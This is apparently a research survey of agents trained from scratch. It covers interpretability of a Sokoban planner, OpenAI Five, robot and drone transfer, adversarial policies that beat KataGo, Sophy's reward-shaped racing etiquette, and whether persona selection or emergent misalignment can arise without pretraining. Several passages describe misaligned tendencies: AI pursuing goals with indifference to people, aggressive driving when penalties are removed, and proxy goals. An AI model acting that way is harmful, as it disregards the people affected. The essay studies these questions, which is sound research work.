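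Eight of the remaining channels mostly mark where the targets are. The reported editing tests covered the channels for paths and next moves but not these eight. Given how the network builds paths, a false target in these channels might well attract a box, much as false cheese attracts the mouse. But this would only move the target. The tendency to push boxes onto targets seems to lie in the weights that start and extend the paths, and no single activation is known to switch it to another tendency, such as pushing boxes into corners.

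The 2025 paper goes further and describes the network as a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. It compares the path activations to a learned measure of value. This measure differs from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 points for every step, because the activations don't record how long a path is. The network usually picks the shorter path only because it finishes building that path first. To demonstrate this, the researchers gave it two partly built paths, one 13 steps long and the other 7. When two squares were missing from each, the network chose the longer path. It chose the shorter path when that path had two squares missing and the longer one had three.

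This is better evidence of goal-directed behavior than the CoinRun agent provides, because the Sokoban network builds and revises plans that lead to its targets. It is less clear whether the network also compares plans by their value. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value but didn't find one, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. The competition between paths, which was found later, could be such a comparison or just a rule that favors whichever path is completed first.

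### Looking for what one expects

All these results depend on what the researchers chose to look for. Mini and colleagues looked for channels that followed the cheese, and Bush and colleagues chose their two kinds of direction before training any probes. A probe for box directions can't reveal a trait nobody has thought of. It can also pick up activations that accompany a plan without affecting it. Taufeeque and colleagues think this explains why edits based on the earlier probes worked less well than direct edits to the path channels.

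Sparse autoencoders depend less on researchers' expectations because they break activations down into features that nobody specified in advance. When the team applied this method to the Sokoban network in the 2024 study, the interpretable features included targets, solved and unsolved boxes, and the agent's next move, all of which were already visible in individual channels. The researchers still had to recognize each feature by eye. The later inspection left 21 of the 96 channels unlabeled and could not explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

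More recent work also looks mainly for maps, predictions and plans. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to study a driving system's plans for its own vehicle and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does something similar for language models that navigate an environment, so its agents are pretrained rather than trained from scratch.

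None of the maze, CoinRun or Sokoban experiments found a group of traits that change together, as traits do along a language model's direction for evil. But these agents do so few different things that such a group would be hard to detect. An agent with many skills, such as the general XLand agent, would be a better test. Researchers could edit its activations during one task, for example to make it more cautious near a chasm, and check whether the same edit also changed how it treats other players or chooses between goals.

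Researchers inspecting an agent trained from scratch would first have to guess which traits to look for. This is easier in a language model, because human text has names for traits like deceit and flattery and contains many examples of each. Researchers can compare the model's activations on text that does and doesn't display a trait. But Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a model learns later, which would make the evidence for personas look stronger than it is. An agent trained from scratch has no features from pretraining, so all of its features may be harder to interpret.

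## Observation of large game-playing and robotic systems

Researchers designed most of the mazes, grids and puzzles described so far to answer a particular question about generalization. Other developers have trained agents from scratch on a much larger scale to win a difficult game or control a real machine. People outside the laboratory have played, raced or flown against some of these agents, and the results give a rough check on whether the laboratory findings hold at scale.

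### A game that kept changing

In the computer game Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases at opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that learned the game by playing against current and older versions of itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agent's total experience was about 40,000 years of play.

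OpenAI Five trained on a restricted version of the game. It could play with only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules determined which items its heroes bought. Within those limits, it played well against unfamiliar opponents, winning 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against teams from the public over four days. Many opponents gave up early, which counted as a win for the agent, but it also won about 99 percent of the games that people played to the end.

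The game itself changed during the ten months of training, because its publisher released new versions. The developers also kept changing the agent's inputs, actions and network. Training a new agent after every change would have taken far too long, so they altered the trained network to fit the new conditions, a procedure they call surgery. The aim was for the new policy $\hat{\pi}$ to behave exactly as the old one did:

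$$\hat{\pi}(o) = \pi(o) \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

To enlarge a layer, for example, the developers gave the new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the units had no effect until further training changed those outgoing weights. Random outgoing weights would have spread noise through the network and caused large updates that destroyed what it had learned. Some changes to the game made an exact match impossible, so the developers settled for an approximate one. They completed more than twenty surgeries, and many other attempts failed.

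After training OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained a second agent from random weights on the final version of the game. This took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, and the new agent won more than 98 percent of its games against the older one, which had stopped improving at a lower level. This resembles the lasting damage from early training that Igl, Nikishin and their colleagues found in much smaller agents. But the new agent also benefited from settings developed during the earlier training, and each agent was trained only once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

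### A robot hand in many simulations

Akkaya and colleagues trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program calculated the turns, and the agent learned only to carry them out. It trained entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

A simulator never matches a real hand exactly, so developers often use domain randomization, varying the simulator's physics and appearance in the hope that reality will fall within the range. The team had set these ranges manually in an earlier project, but this time a program started with a single simulation and widened the ranges as the agent improved.

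The researchers compared the two approaches on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 positions. These are the average numbers of positions reached, with ten trials on the real robot for each policy:

| Policy | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from the earlier project, original results | 43.4 | 18.8 |
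| Same policy after changes to the robot and simulator | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, ranges widened automatically | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| As above, with longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The earlier policy lost most of its skill on the real robot, presumably because the team had since modified the hardware and the simulator. The policies in the third and fourth rows trained for the same time and differed only in the range of simulations they trained in. They scored about the same in simulation, but one did roughly five times as well on the robot. As in CoinRun, the variety of training affected performance, as well as the amount.

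With the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed half of a difficult sequence of turns in six of ten trials and the full sequence in two. In those trials, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. When the system estimated this from camera images instead, it completed half the sequence twice and never completed all of it.

The network used its memory to adjust to the hand and cube during a trial. In simulation, its later flips of the cube took about 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then sped up again. This resembles the hedging that Ghosh and colleagues recommend, because the policy acts as if its environment were still uncertain. The real hand could keep turning the cube while wearing a rubber glove, with some of its fingers tied together, or while someone poked it with a toy giraffe. The network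 had not trained under these conditions, but Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how often it succeeded in them.

### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and can capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. "Visits" measure the amount of search, and about 64 visits per move are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

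Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker started from random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo. It could see which moves KataGo's network favored in any position, but it had no access to the weights. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained a new attacker, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's training.

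The second attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. With 10 million visits per move, which would take a powerful home computer more than an hour, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

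The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method by studying its games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be almost certain to win.

This is better described as a capability failure than as goal misgeneralization. KataGo badly misjudges whether the ring is safe, but its play remains consistent with trying to win.

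### Why the defenses did not spread

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against an updated KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different version of the ring to win 47 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

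Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In each case they trained a new attacker against the defended program:

| Defense | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, up to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice, including newly discovered attacks, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
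| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 percent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another attacker was trained with less than 5 percent as much computation as the program from the nine-round experiment. It beat that program in 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

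Nearly all the reliable attacks used some form of ring. They varied in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it, but people find these variations minor and easy to handle. KataGo learned to stop a particular attack fairly easily, but this defense generalized poorly to close variations, even though the network was already superhuman at the rest of the game. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing.

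Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program based on a transformer, which can directly compare distant parts of the board, and it had the same weakness as KataGo. This is evidence against the explanation suggested by KataGo's developer, that its convolutional network might have caused the weakness by learning a local method of judging groups that fails for large ones. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play the likely cause, although they can't rule out a problem with deep learning more generally.

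Self-play can leave such a gap because both players have the same weaknesses. If neither recognizes that a ring is in danger, neither will try to capture it, so the mistake goes unpunished and training does not correct it. If the mistake decides only one practice game in 100,000, correcting it would change the program's average results by at most a thousandth of a percentage point. But an opponent that can bring about the same position in every game can win almost every time.

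Rare distinguishing levels pose a similar problem. The Go attackers play much the same role as the adversary in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' minimax regret training. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, but Tseng and colleagues did not test this.

### Teaching a racing agent manners

Gran Turismo Sophy, made by Sony AI, races cars in a realistic PlayStation game. Its developers wanted to shape how it behaved towards other drivers as well as how fast it drove. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, report that Sophy learned to drive alone on the track from more than 45,000 hours of practice, or about five years. It beat the best human lap times on all three tracks they used.

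Racing against others required more than speed. When the reward was only for progress along the track, the agent could learn to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a pass. The developers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars. If $d_i$ is how far ahead opponent $i$ is, with a negative value for a car behind, and $d_i'$ is the same distance one step later, the extra reward is essentially

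$$R_{\text{pass}} = \sum_i (d_i - d_i')$$

The agent loses as much reward for falling back ten meters as it gains for moving forward ten meters, so it can't collect reward in a loop as the bicycle agent did.

Etiquette was harder to express as a number. Human judges, called stewards, consider context when deciding whether a driver deserves a penalty for a collision. The agent received only a signal that two cars had touched. The developers tried to write rules that assigned blame more precisely, but the stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The developers eventually penalized Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it, and added larger penalties for collisions likely to be unacceptable, such as hitting a car from behind at high speed.

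The agents seem to have shown no courtesy without being trained to. When the developers removed some or all of the collision penalties, the agents became notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged them "much too unsportsmanlike". Raising the general penalty on the fastest track made the agent very timid. This single change in the reward changed behavior broadly, but the agent need not have acquired anything like a timid character, because staying away from other cars is a direct way to avoid the penalty.

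Sophy did not deliberately exploit human drivers' blind spots either. Its developers attribute this apparent courtesy to its training: it had practiced only against opponents that could see in every direction, so it never had a chance to learn the tactic.

The choice of opponents also affected the agent's conduct. An agent trained only against copies of itself was poorly prepared for human drivers and could hit them from behind when they braked a fraction of a second earlier than expected. Agents trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers became too aggressive, while those trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. The developers settled on a mixture of earlier agents and built-in drivers.

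Some situations rarely came up by chance. For example, a car can overtake on a long straight by following closely behind another to reduce air resistance, then pulling out to pass. If the car in front always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. A retired competitive player helped the developers identify important situations like this, and they built training scenarios around them. They also had to keep a fixed share of each scenario in every batch of training data, because otherwise the agent tended to lose some skills while practicing others.

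In July 2021, a team of four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70, partly because of penalties. The developers then enlarged the network, improved the training and the mix of opponents, and slightly changed the rewards. Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

Some faults remained. In the last race, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. Sophy often overtook at the first opportunity, even if this left its opponent enough room to pass it again. It also fought to pass drivers who were about to slow down for a penalty anyway. Starts were a particular problem, because eight Sophy cars could get through the first bends fairly smoothly, but when Sophy and people raced together, their cars kept bumping into each other. For the last race, the developers used one policy for the first 2,100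 meters and a slightly more competitive one after that.

### Robots outside the simulator

Swift, a small racing drone, had to transfer skills learned in simulation to the physical world. Its control policy trained for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one computer. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced Swift against three human champions through a course of seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

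The researchers then flew the drone around the real course for about 50 seconds and measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulation. They added these errors to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

This small amount of real data made a large difference. In simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, Swift completed the course every time, while policies trained in the original simulation or with domain randomization could not complete a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since only Swift had used the real data. When they gave the other methods the same information about sensor errors, those methods improved but still did not finish reliably.

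Domain randomization worked better for the robot hand than for the racing drone Swift, perhaps because the range of simulated conditions in the hand's training grew automatically and the hand's network could adjust during a trial, while Swift's control network has no memory. A racing drone also flies close to its physical limits, where a small error can end the race.

Swift's remaining failures mostly match gaps in its training. Its camera system can fail if the lighting changes, and it never learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can sometimes do. Its control policy receives no information about the other drone, so it flies as fast as it can whether it is far ahead or far behind. Four of its ten losses involved a collision with its opponent.

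Developers also commonly train walking robots in simulation, varying properties such as ground friction and the weight the robot carries. This prepares the robot for surfaces and loads within the simulated range, but doesn't guarantee sensible behavior in other situations, such as when a leg fails in a way that was never simulated.

Many newer robots fall outside this comparison because they use pretrained models. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, build on models that had already learned from text and images, and they also learn from human demonstrations. If such a robot copes with an unfamiliar object, its ability may come from pretraining. In some robots, a pretrained model chooses what to do, and a separate controller, trained in simulation, keeps the robot balanced. Only the controller could count as an agent trained from scratch.

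### How these systems reach the public

These systems faced conditions that their developers could not fully control, including the tactics of unfamiliar players, worn hardware and new versions of a game. Laboratory tests rarely include so many changes at once. But the developers were trying to build working systems, and they chose which results to show with that goal in mind.

Sophy's skills kept fluctuating even after its overall performance had stopped improving, so a later version might overtake better but handle a particular bend worse. The developers saved many versions, tested them in simulated races, and had a committee choose the most competitive and best-behaved ones. Professional test drivers then raced against the finalists. The agent that the public saw was therefore better than a typical result of the same training. The published list of changes to OpenAI Five is also selective,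 since it leaves out those that the developers had to undo because training failed.

Large systems are also expensive to train more than once, though Wurman and colleagues trained 15 agents with different seeds to drive alone on one track, and all became faster than the best human. OpenAI Five was a single run with a complicated history, so it is weak evidence about its training method.

Good results against ordinary opponents are weak evidence that an agent has no serious flaws. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues published an attack that an expert could learn from game records. OpenAI Five played against the public for four days, and its opponents were people rather than programs trained to find its weaknesses.

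## Whether anything like persona selection occurs in agents trained from scratch

In the persona selection model, post-training picks out one of many characters that a language model already contains. An agent trained from scratch has no characters from human text, but its early training might still leave it with several patterns of behavior, from which later experience could select one. Four tests can show how close an agent comes to this:

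- Repertoire: the agent has several whole patterns of behavior before the shaping begins.
- Coherence: the traits within a pattern go together, even where the task does not require it.
- Economy: a little data is enough to pick out one pattern.
- Reach: the choice then governs what the agent does in unrelated situations.

If the persona explanation is right, the GPT-4o model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned passes all four tests, since 6,000 coding examples changed even its advice about marriage. A washing machine passes the tests of repertoire and economy, because one turn of the dial selects a program, but the dial changes only how the machine washes laundry. Brown and Young's maze agents had coherent preferences among two dozen objects, but they fail the repertoire test because training created those preferences rather than selecting them from ones the agents already had.

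### Adaptation within an episode

An agent with memory can change its behavior while its weights stay fixed. Researchers encourage this through meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks and gets several attempts at each. To do well in later attempts, it has to use what happened in earlier ones.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) did this on a very large scale. Its agent, AdA, acts in an extended version of XLand where each task can have its own rules about what happens when objects meet. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. Some tasks hide these rules, so the agent has to discover them by experimenting. Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. AdA keeps its memory from one trial to the next and loses it when a new task begins.

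AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Early in training it also learned from a smaller agent, which had itself learned from scratch. AdA improved with more trials on over 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks. In one hand-made task, it tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then carried out the solution more and more efficiently. Across 30 such tasks, it improved about as fast as human players. Thirteen trials contain at most 3,900 steps, or about one for every 26 million steps of training, so AdA easily passes the test of economy.

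It is harder to say what AdA is selecting from. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) studied this question in much simpler agents. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the correct probability of each possible task, updates these probabilities after every observation, and takes the actions that earn the most on average. The researchers picked 14 tasks for which they could calculate Bayes-optimal behavior. Ten were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next flip of a biased coin, and four were choices between two slot machines with unknown payoffs.

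In one version, a machine's chance of paying out could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next pull will win:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{w + 1}{w + l + 2}$$

A machine that has paid out on three of four pulls has an estimated 67 percent chance of paying out on the next pull, compared with 50 percent for an untried machine. The best policy also accounts for how much the agent could learn by trying the untried machine.

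The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. Mikulik and colleagues could also translate a network's memory into the ideal agent's memory and get nearly the same outputs. Translating in the other direction sometimes worked less well, probably because the networks stored details they didn't need, such as the order of heads and tails.

The same kind of calculation could produce something much like emergent misalignment. Suppose that half of an agent's training worlds are harsh and half are mild. In harsh worlds, 90 percent of berries are poisonous and 90 percent of strangers attack. In mild worlds, both figures are 10 percent. A Bayes-optimal agent starts each episode with a 50 percent estimate that the first stranger it meets will attack. If it eats two berries before meeting any strangers and both are poisonous, its estimate that the world is harsh rises to about 99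 percent and its estimate of an attack rises to 89 percent, which changes how it will treat strangers.

Within an episode, this imaginary agent would pass all four tests. It would have a bold and a cautious way of behaving, each applying to both food and strangers, and its experience with two berries would determine which one it used. An agent that starts from random weights could therefore still select from a repertoire, but only if its training worlds linked one trait to another, as human text links malicious code to other malicious behavior.

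The experiments don't show such a link. In the slot machine tasks, one machine's payouts carry no information about the other's. The Adaptive Agents Team measured how well AdA solved each task, not whether a discovery about one kind of object changed how it behaved toward unrelated ones. AdA also struggled with situations that were extremely rare in its training. It could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex tasks, meta-training may not find the Bayes-optimal solution.

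AdA also differs in what it selects. It works out how its current world behaves but receives its goal as input, and it loses what it has worked out when its memory resets. This is more like a language model responding to a prompt than one being fine-tuned. But changes in memory and changes in weights could be connected. If a trainer rewarded the imaginary agent for avoiding berries in every world, the easiest change to its weights might be one that makes it start each episode as if the world were harsh, which would make it wary of strangers too. Neither experiment tested for this.

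*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) comes closer to giving such agents a temperament. A Bayes-optimal agent considers only its average expected return, so it is indifferent to risk. By altering meta-training, the researchers produced some agents that were sensitive to risk and others that acted differently when they recognized that they lacked knowledge. Such traits could affect many decisions, but the altered training created them rather than selecting among temperaments the agents already had.

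### Skills learned without reward

In unsupervised skill discovery, researchers deliberately train an agent to have a repertoire of behaviors, each with its own code. The agent learns these behaviors by exploring without a task reward. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) describes the aim as learning diverse and useful behaviors from scratch, without data, prior knowledge or supervision. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ chooses an action $a$ based on the situation $s$ and the code $z$. The agent receives a random code at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end.

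One early method, variational intrinsic control, encourages skills with distinguishable outcomes, so that an observer could guess the code from where the agent ends up. The widely used method DIAYN follows a similar principle. *METRA* (2023) instead encourages the agent to travel far. A network $\phi$ assigns each state a position on an internal map, on which neighboring states can be at most 1 apart. As *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) explains, each step then earns

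$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$$

which is the distance the agent has moved on the map in the direction $z$. Over a whole episode, the intermediate positions cancel out, and the total depends only on where the agent started and finished. If $z$ points east, an agent that takes 50 steps east earns 50, while one that wanders around and returns earns nothing. The agent therefore learns a different journey for each direction. It also learns to move as fast as possible, which *Divide, Discover, Deploy* points out may not be desirable. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) adds a code for how long each cycle of a repeated movement takes.

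The agent may need very little reward to find the right code. Suppose a new task rewards progress toward a distant flag. The agent tries the code for east and earns 30, then tries the code for north and earns 40. If each journey covers 50 units, the flag must lie to the northeast, slightly more north than east, and the code for that direction will earn the full 50. The agent can work this out from two episodes, although it needed far more experience to learn the skills.

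According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), experiments with METRA and its successor CSF first train the skills and then a controller that picks among them. The paper's own agent, Wayfarer, combines these phases. Its choices during a task affect which skills it learns, so it has no finished set of skills before the shaping begins.

METRA and CSF meet the repertoire test more clearly than any other candidate because their designers set out to create a repertoire. They meet the coherence test less well. A code for running east also sets the agent's speed and posture, but these go together mainly because running requires all of them. By contrast, a person can write insecure code without giving bad advice on marriage. METRA's codes also represent directions of change within one environment, and the method gives no reason to expect the code for east to produce any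 particular behavior in an unrelated task.

The code works like a built-in version of the switch that researchers looked for in the maze network, because a trainer can set it directly. When developers fine-tune a language model, they instead change its weights, and a new persona appears as a result. Researchers could look for this effect in a skill-learning agent by keeping its codes random and rewarding it for running east in one part of its world. If it then ran east everywhere, whatever its code, the training would have selected a whole skill rather than a local response. Repeating the experiment with a control agent that lacked the learned skills would show whether those skills caused this.

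### Conventions learned in self-play

Agents that train by cooperating with copies of themselves, called self-play, often develop private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, players work together to play cards in the right order. They can see everyone's cards except their own, and they can give each other hints about the color or number of their cards. Self-play agents learn to give these hints a second meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the leftmost card. This convention works well between agents that trained together but doesn't help with an unfamiliar partner.

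The rules of Hanabi treat all colors alike, so agents could use "red" or any other color to signal the leftmost card, and nothing in the rules leads two separately trained agents to choose the same one. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed a training method that removes conventions based on such interchangeable labels. *The Convention Gap* (2026) reports that agents trained this way scored higher with human partners than self-play agents did. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that self-play agents did badly with people in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

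In the board game Diplomacy, agents can learn incompatible strategies. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA on a version of the game without messages between players. DORA became superhuman at the two-player game. In the full seven-player game, a single DORA agent did no better than average against six agents based on human data, and a single agent based on human data lost by a wide margin against six DORA agents. DORA had learned a way of playing that works with other DORA agents but differs radically from how humans play. Bakhtin and colleagues think there may be a wide range of such stable ways to play.

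This range of conventions exists across training runs. An ordinary self-play agent learns only one way of playing, so it fails the test of repertoire, even though its convention may look like a character that training has picked from the range. It also fails the test of economy, because it can't switch when it meets a partner with other habits.

The conventions within one agent do seem to be connected. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, measured how much Hanabi players rely on them. For every card played, they calculated the probability of failure if hints had only their literal meaning, and compared the average with how often the plays really failed:

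$$\text{convention gap} = \text{predicted failure rate} - \text{actual failure rate}$$

For five levels of agents, the researchers measured how far the percentage of plays that failed fell below the percentage implied by the literal hints. Level 1 learns to take hints literally, and each later level learns to interpret the play of the level below. The gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. It was 26.2 points for people on a website whose community publishes and teaches its conventions.

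Fukushima and Puphal then prevented the agents from playing cards in situations where they relied heavily on conventions. Blocking plays in one situation lowered the score only slightly, because the agents made some of those plays in other situations instead. Blocking plays in several situations at once lowered it by 1.84 points per game, more than twice the 0.77-point sum of the separate losses. The conventions therefore act as substitutes, each partly making up for the loss of another. This differs from a coherent character, in which one trait makes the others more likely.

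The human players also sometimes gave a hint about one card to tell a partner to play a different one, a convention the agents lacked. When people did this with a color hint, the convention gap was 61 points, compared with 14 points for level-5 agents in the same situation. Worse play does not explain the difference, since the level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points per game and the human players averaged 18.52.

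### An agent that meets many partners

Training with a variety of partners can give an agent more than one way to cooperate. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method for training a set of deliberately different conventions. The researchers tested it and three other agents with 25 people in an Overcooked kitchen. The players followed several conventions, and CoMeDi did well partly because it had discovered more than one of them. It was the only agent to average more than the 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner.

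Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the environment as well as the partners. They began with a simple game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with the goals in many places could handle new goal locations but did worse with new partners. The agents had still formed private conventions despite the variety in their environment.

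The same thing happened in Overcooked, where the researchers trained a group of self-play agents on many generated kitchens. When holding an onion just below a pot, some agents preferred to move left and others to go up and use the pot.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a new agent, the cooperator, with the whole group as its partners, including early versions that still played badly. The cooperator also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. In the meeting game, it did about twice as well as the self-play agents when both the partner and the goal positions were new. In Overcooked, 73 people each played with it and with five other agents in kitchens it had not trained in. Teams with the cooperator scored highest, and the players rated it best at adapting to them. Its network had learned to represent the partner's skill level without being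 given that information.

The cooperator passes the test of economy because it adjusts to a new partner within a 200-step game. It probably has something like a repertoire, since it learned to work with many kinds of partner beforehand. A partner's skill level is also a fairly general trait that affects many actions. But the cooperator only selects a response to its partner's character, and its own aim is always to deliver more soup.

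The following table compares the candidates. The verdicts on coherence and reach are partly guesses, because most of the experiments measured neither directly.

| Candidate | Repertoire | Coherence | Economy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdA | Partly | Not tested | Yes | Lasts for one task |
| Skill discovery | Yes, by design | Weak | Yes, in simple cases | Not shown |
| Self-play agent | No | Partly | No | New levels of the same game |
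| Cooperator | Partly | Partly | Yes | New kitchens and partners |

### Must such agents be alien?

If a persona is a character learned from human text, then Marks and colleagues are right that agents trained from scratch have none. But one of their reasons for expecting language models to use personas does not depend on text. They argue that a network that can simulate many agents with different goals already has a flexible way to produce goal-directed behavior. They expect training to tend to reuse this ability because that is easier than building a new one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. If so, an agent trained from scratch that had learned to model many partners might also reuse that ability to produce its own behavior.

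Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, gives a reason to doubt that persona selection occurs in agents trained from scratch. He points out that when a language model writes, its predictions of the next word are also its behavior, so a model that learns to predict kind people learns to write kindly. Observation doesn't normally shape behavior this way. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and what queuing leads to, but will join the queue only if they already want ice cream. Other people's behavior is likewise just information to a reinforcement-learning agent, whose desires have to come from reward.

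In the Overcooked cooperator, for example, one part of the network predicts what will happen next and another chooses actions, so the agent can learn to recognize a clumsy partner without becoming clumsy itself.

Byrnes uses a partly invented example to illustrate how much of language models' ability comes from imitation. A model with random weights might have a probability of $10^{-50}$ of writing a certain difficult proof. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1 percent, and all later training might raise it to 30 percent. Pretraining would account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total increase. On this view, post-training mostly makes some pretrained patterns more likely than others, much as in the persona selection model.

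The links between traits come from pretraining too. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes imagines training text in which everyone who promised to be honest then lied. In that case, training a model on the statement "I will be honest" would make it lie. An agent trained from scratch has only the links found in its own environment, like the one between berries and strangers.

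Byrnes draws a much stronger conclusion about future "brain-like" AI, which would get its abilities from reinforcement learning and planning rather than imitation. Byrnes expects that such an AI would, by default, pursue its goals with complete indifference to people. The exception would be an AI whose reward function made kindness and following norms seem good in themselves, as human social instincts do. Byrnes considers writing such a function an unsolved problem. One result from existing agents fits part of this argument. When Gran Turismo Sophy's developers removed its penalties for collisions, it drove much too aggressively, so its courteous driving depended on reward. But Sophy has no information about people beyond the racetrack, so its aggression is weak evidence about how a more general agent would treat them.

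A commenter on the 2026 post made a similar point, saying that the chess computer Deep Blue would not have sacrificed a pawn to save humanity, but would not have tried to bribe a judge either. The commenter added that evolution produced something like human morality rather than ruthless optimizers, perhaps because morality works better when data and computation are limited. Byrnes replied that an agent can make mistakes and still be indifferent to others. He also argued that narrow programs are harmless because they can't think beyond their game, and that people will eventually build broader ones.

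A commenter on Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* suggested that reinforcement learning might produce a collection of heuristics, pulls and aversions that do not add up to coherent behavior in new situations. The CoinRun agents, whose actors and critics had learned different proxies, look more like such collections than like ruthless planners. Byrnes replied that agents that keep learning will get used to each new situation, so they will rarely be far from their experience. The CoinRun agents had stopped learning before their tests, so their behavior doesn't show whether he is right.

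One argument against both Byrnes and Marks et al. is that training with many other agents could build a repertoire of roles without any human text. In self-play, one network plays every role, so what it learns about its partner's part is also something it does itself when it plays that part. This weakens the separation between predicting and acting. In new tasks, two copies of a version of AdA trained partly on cooperative tasks worked out how to divide the labor, for example by passing objects over a wall. They did far better than one copy with a partner that acted at random. The reward encouraged this only by giving both players the same goal. With a wider variety of partners and aims, such a network might learn many more roles, and which traits tend to occur together.

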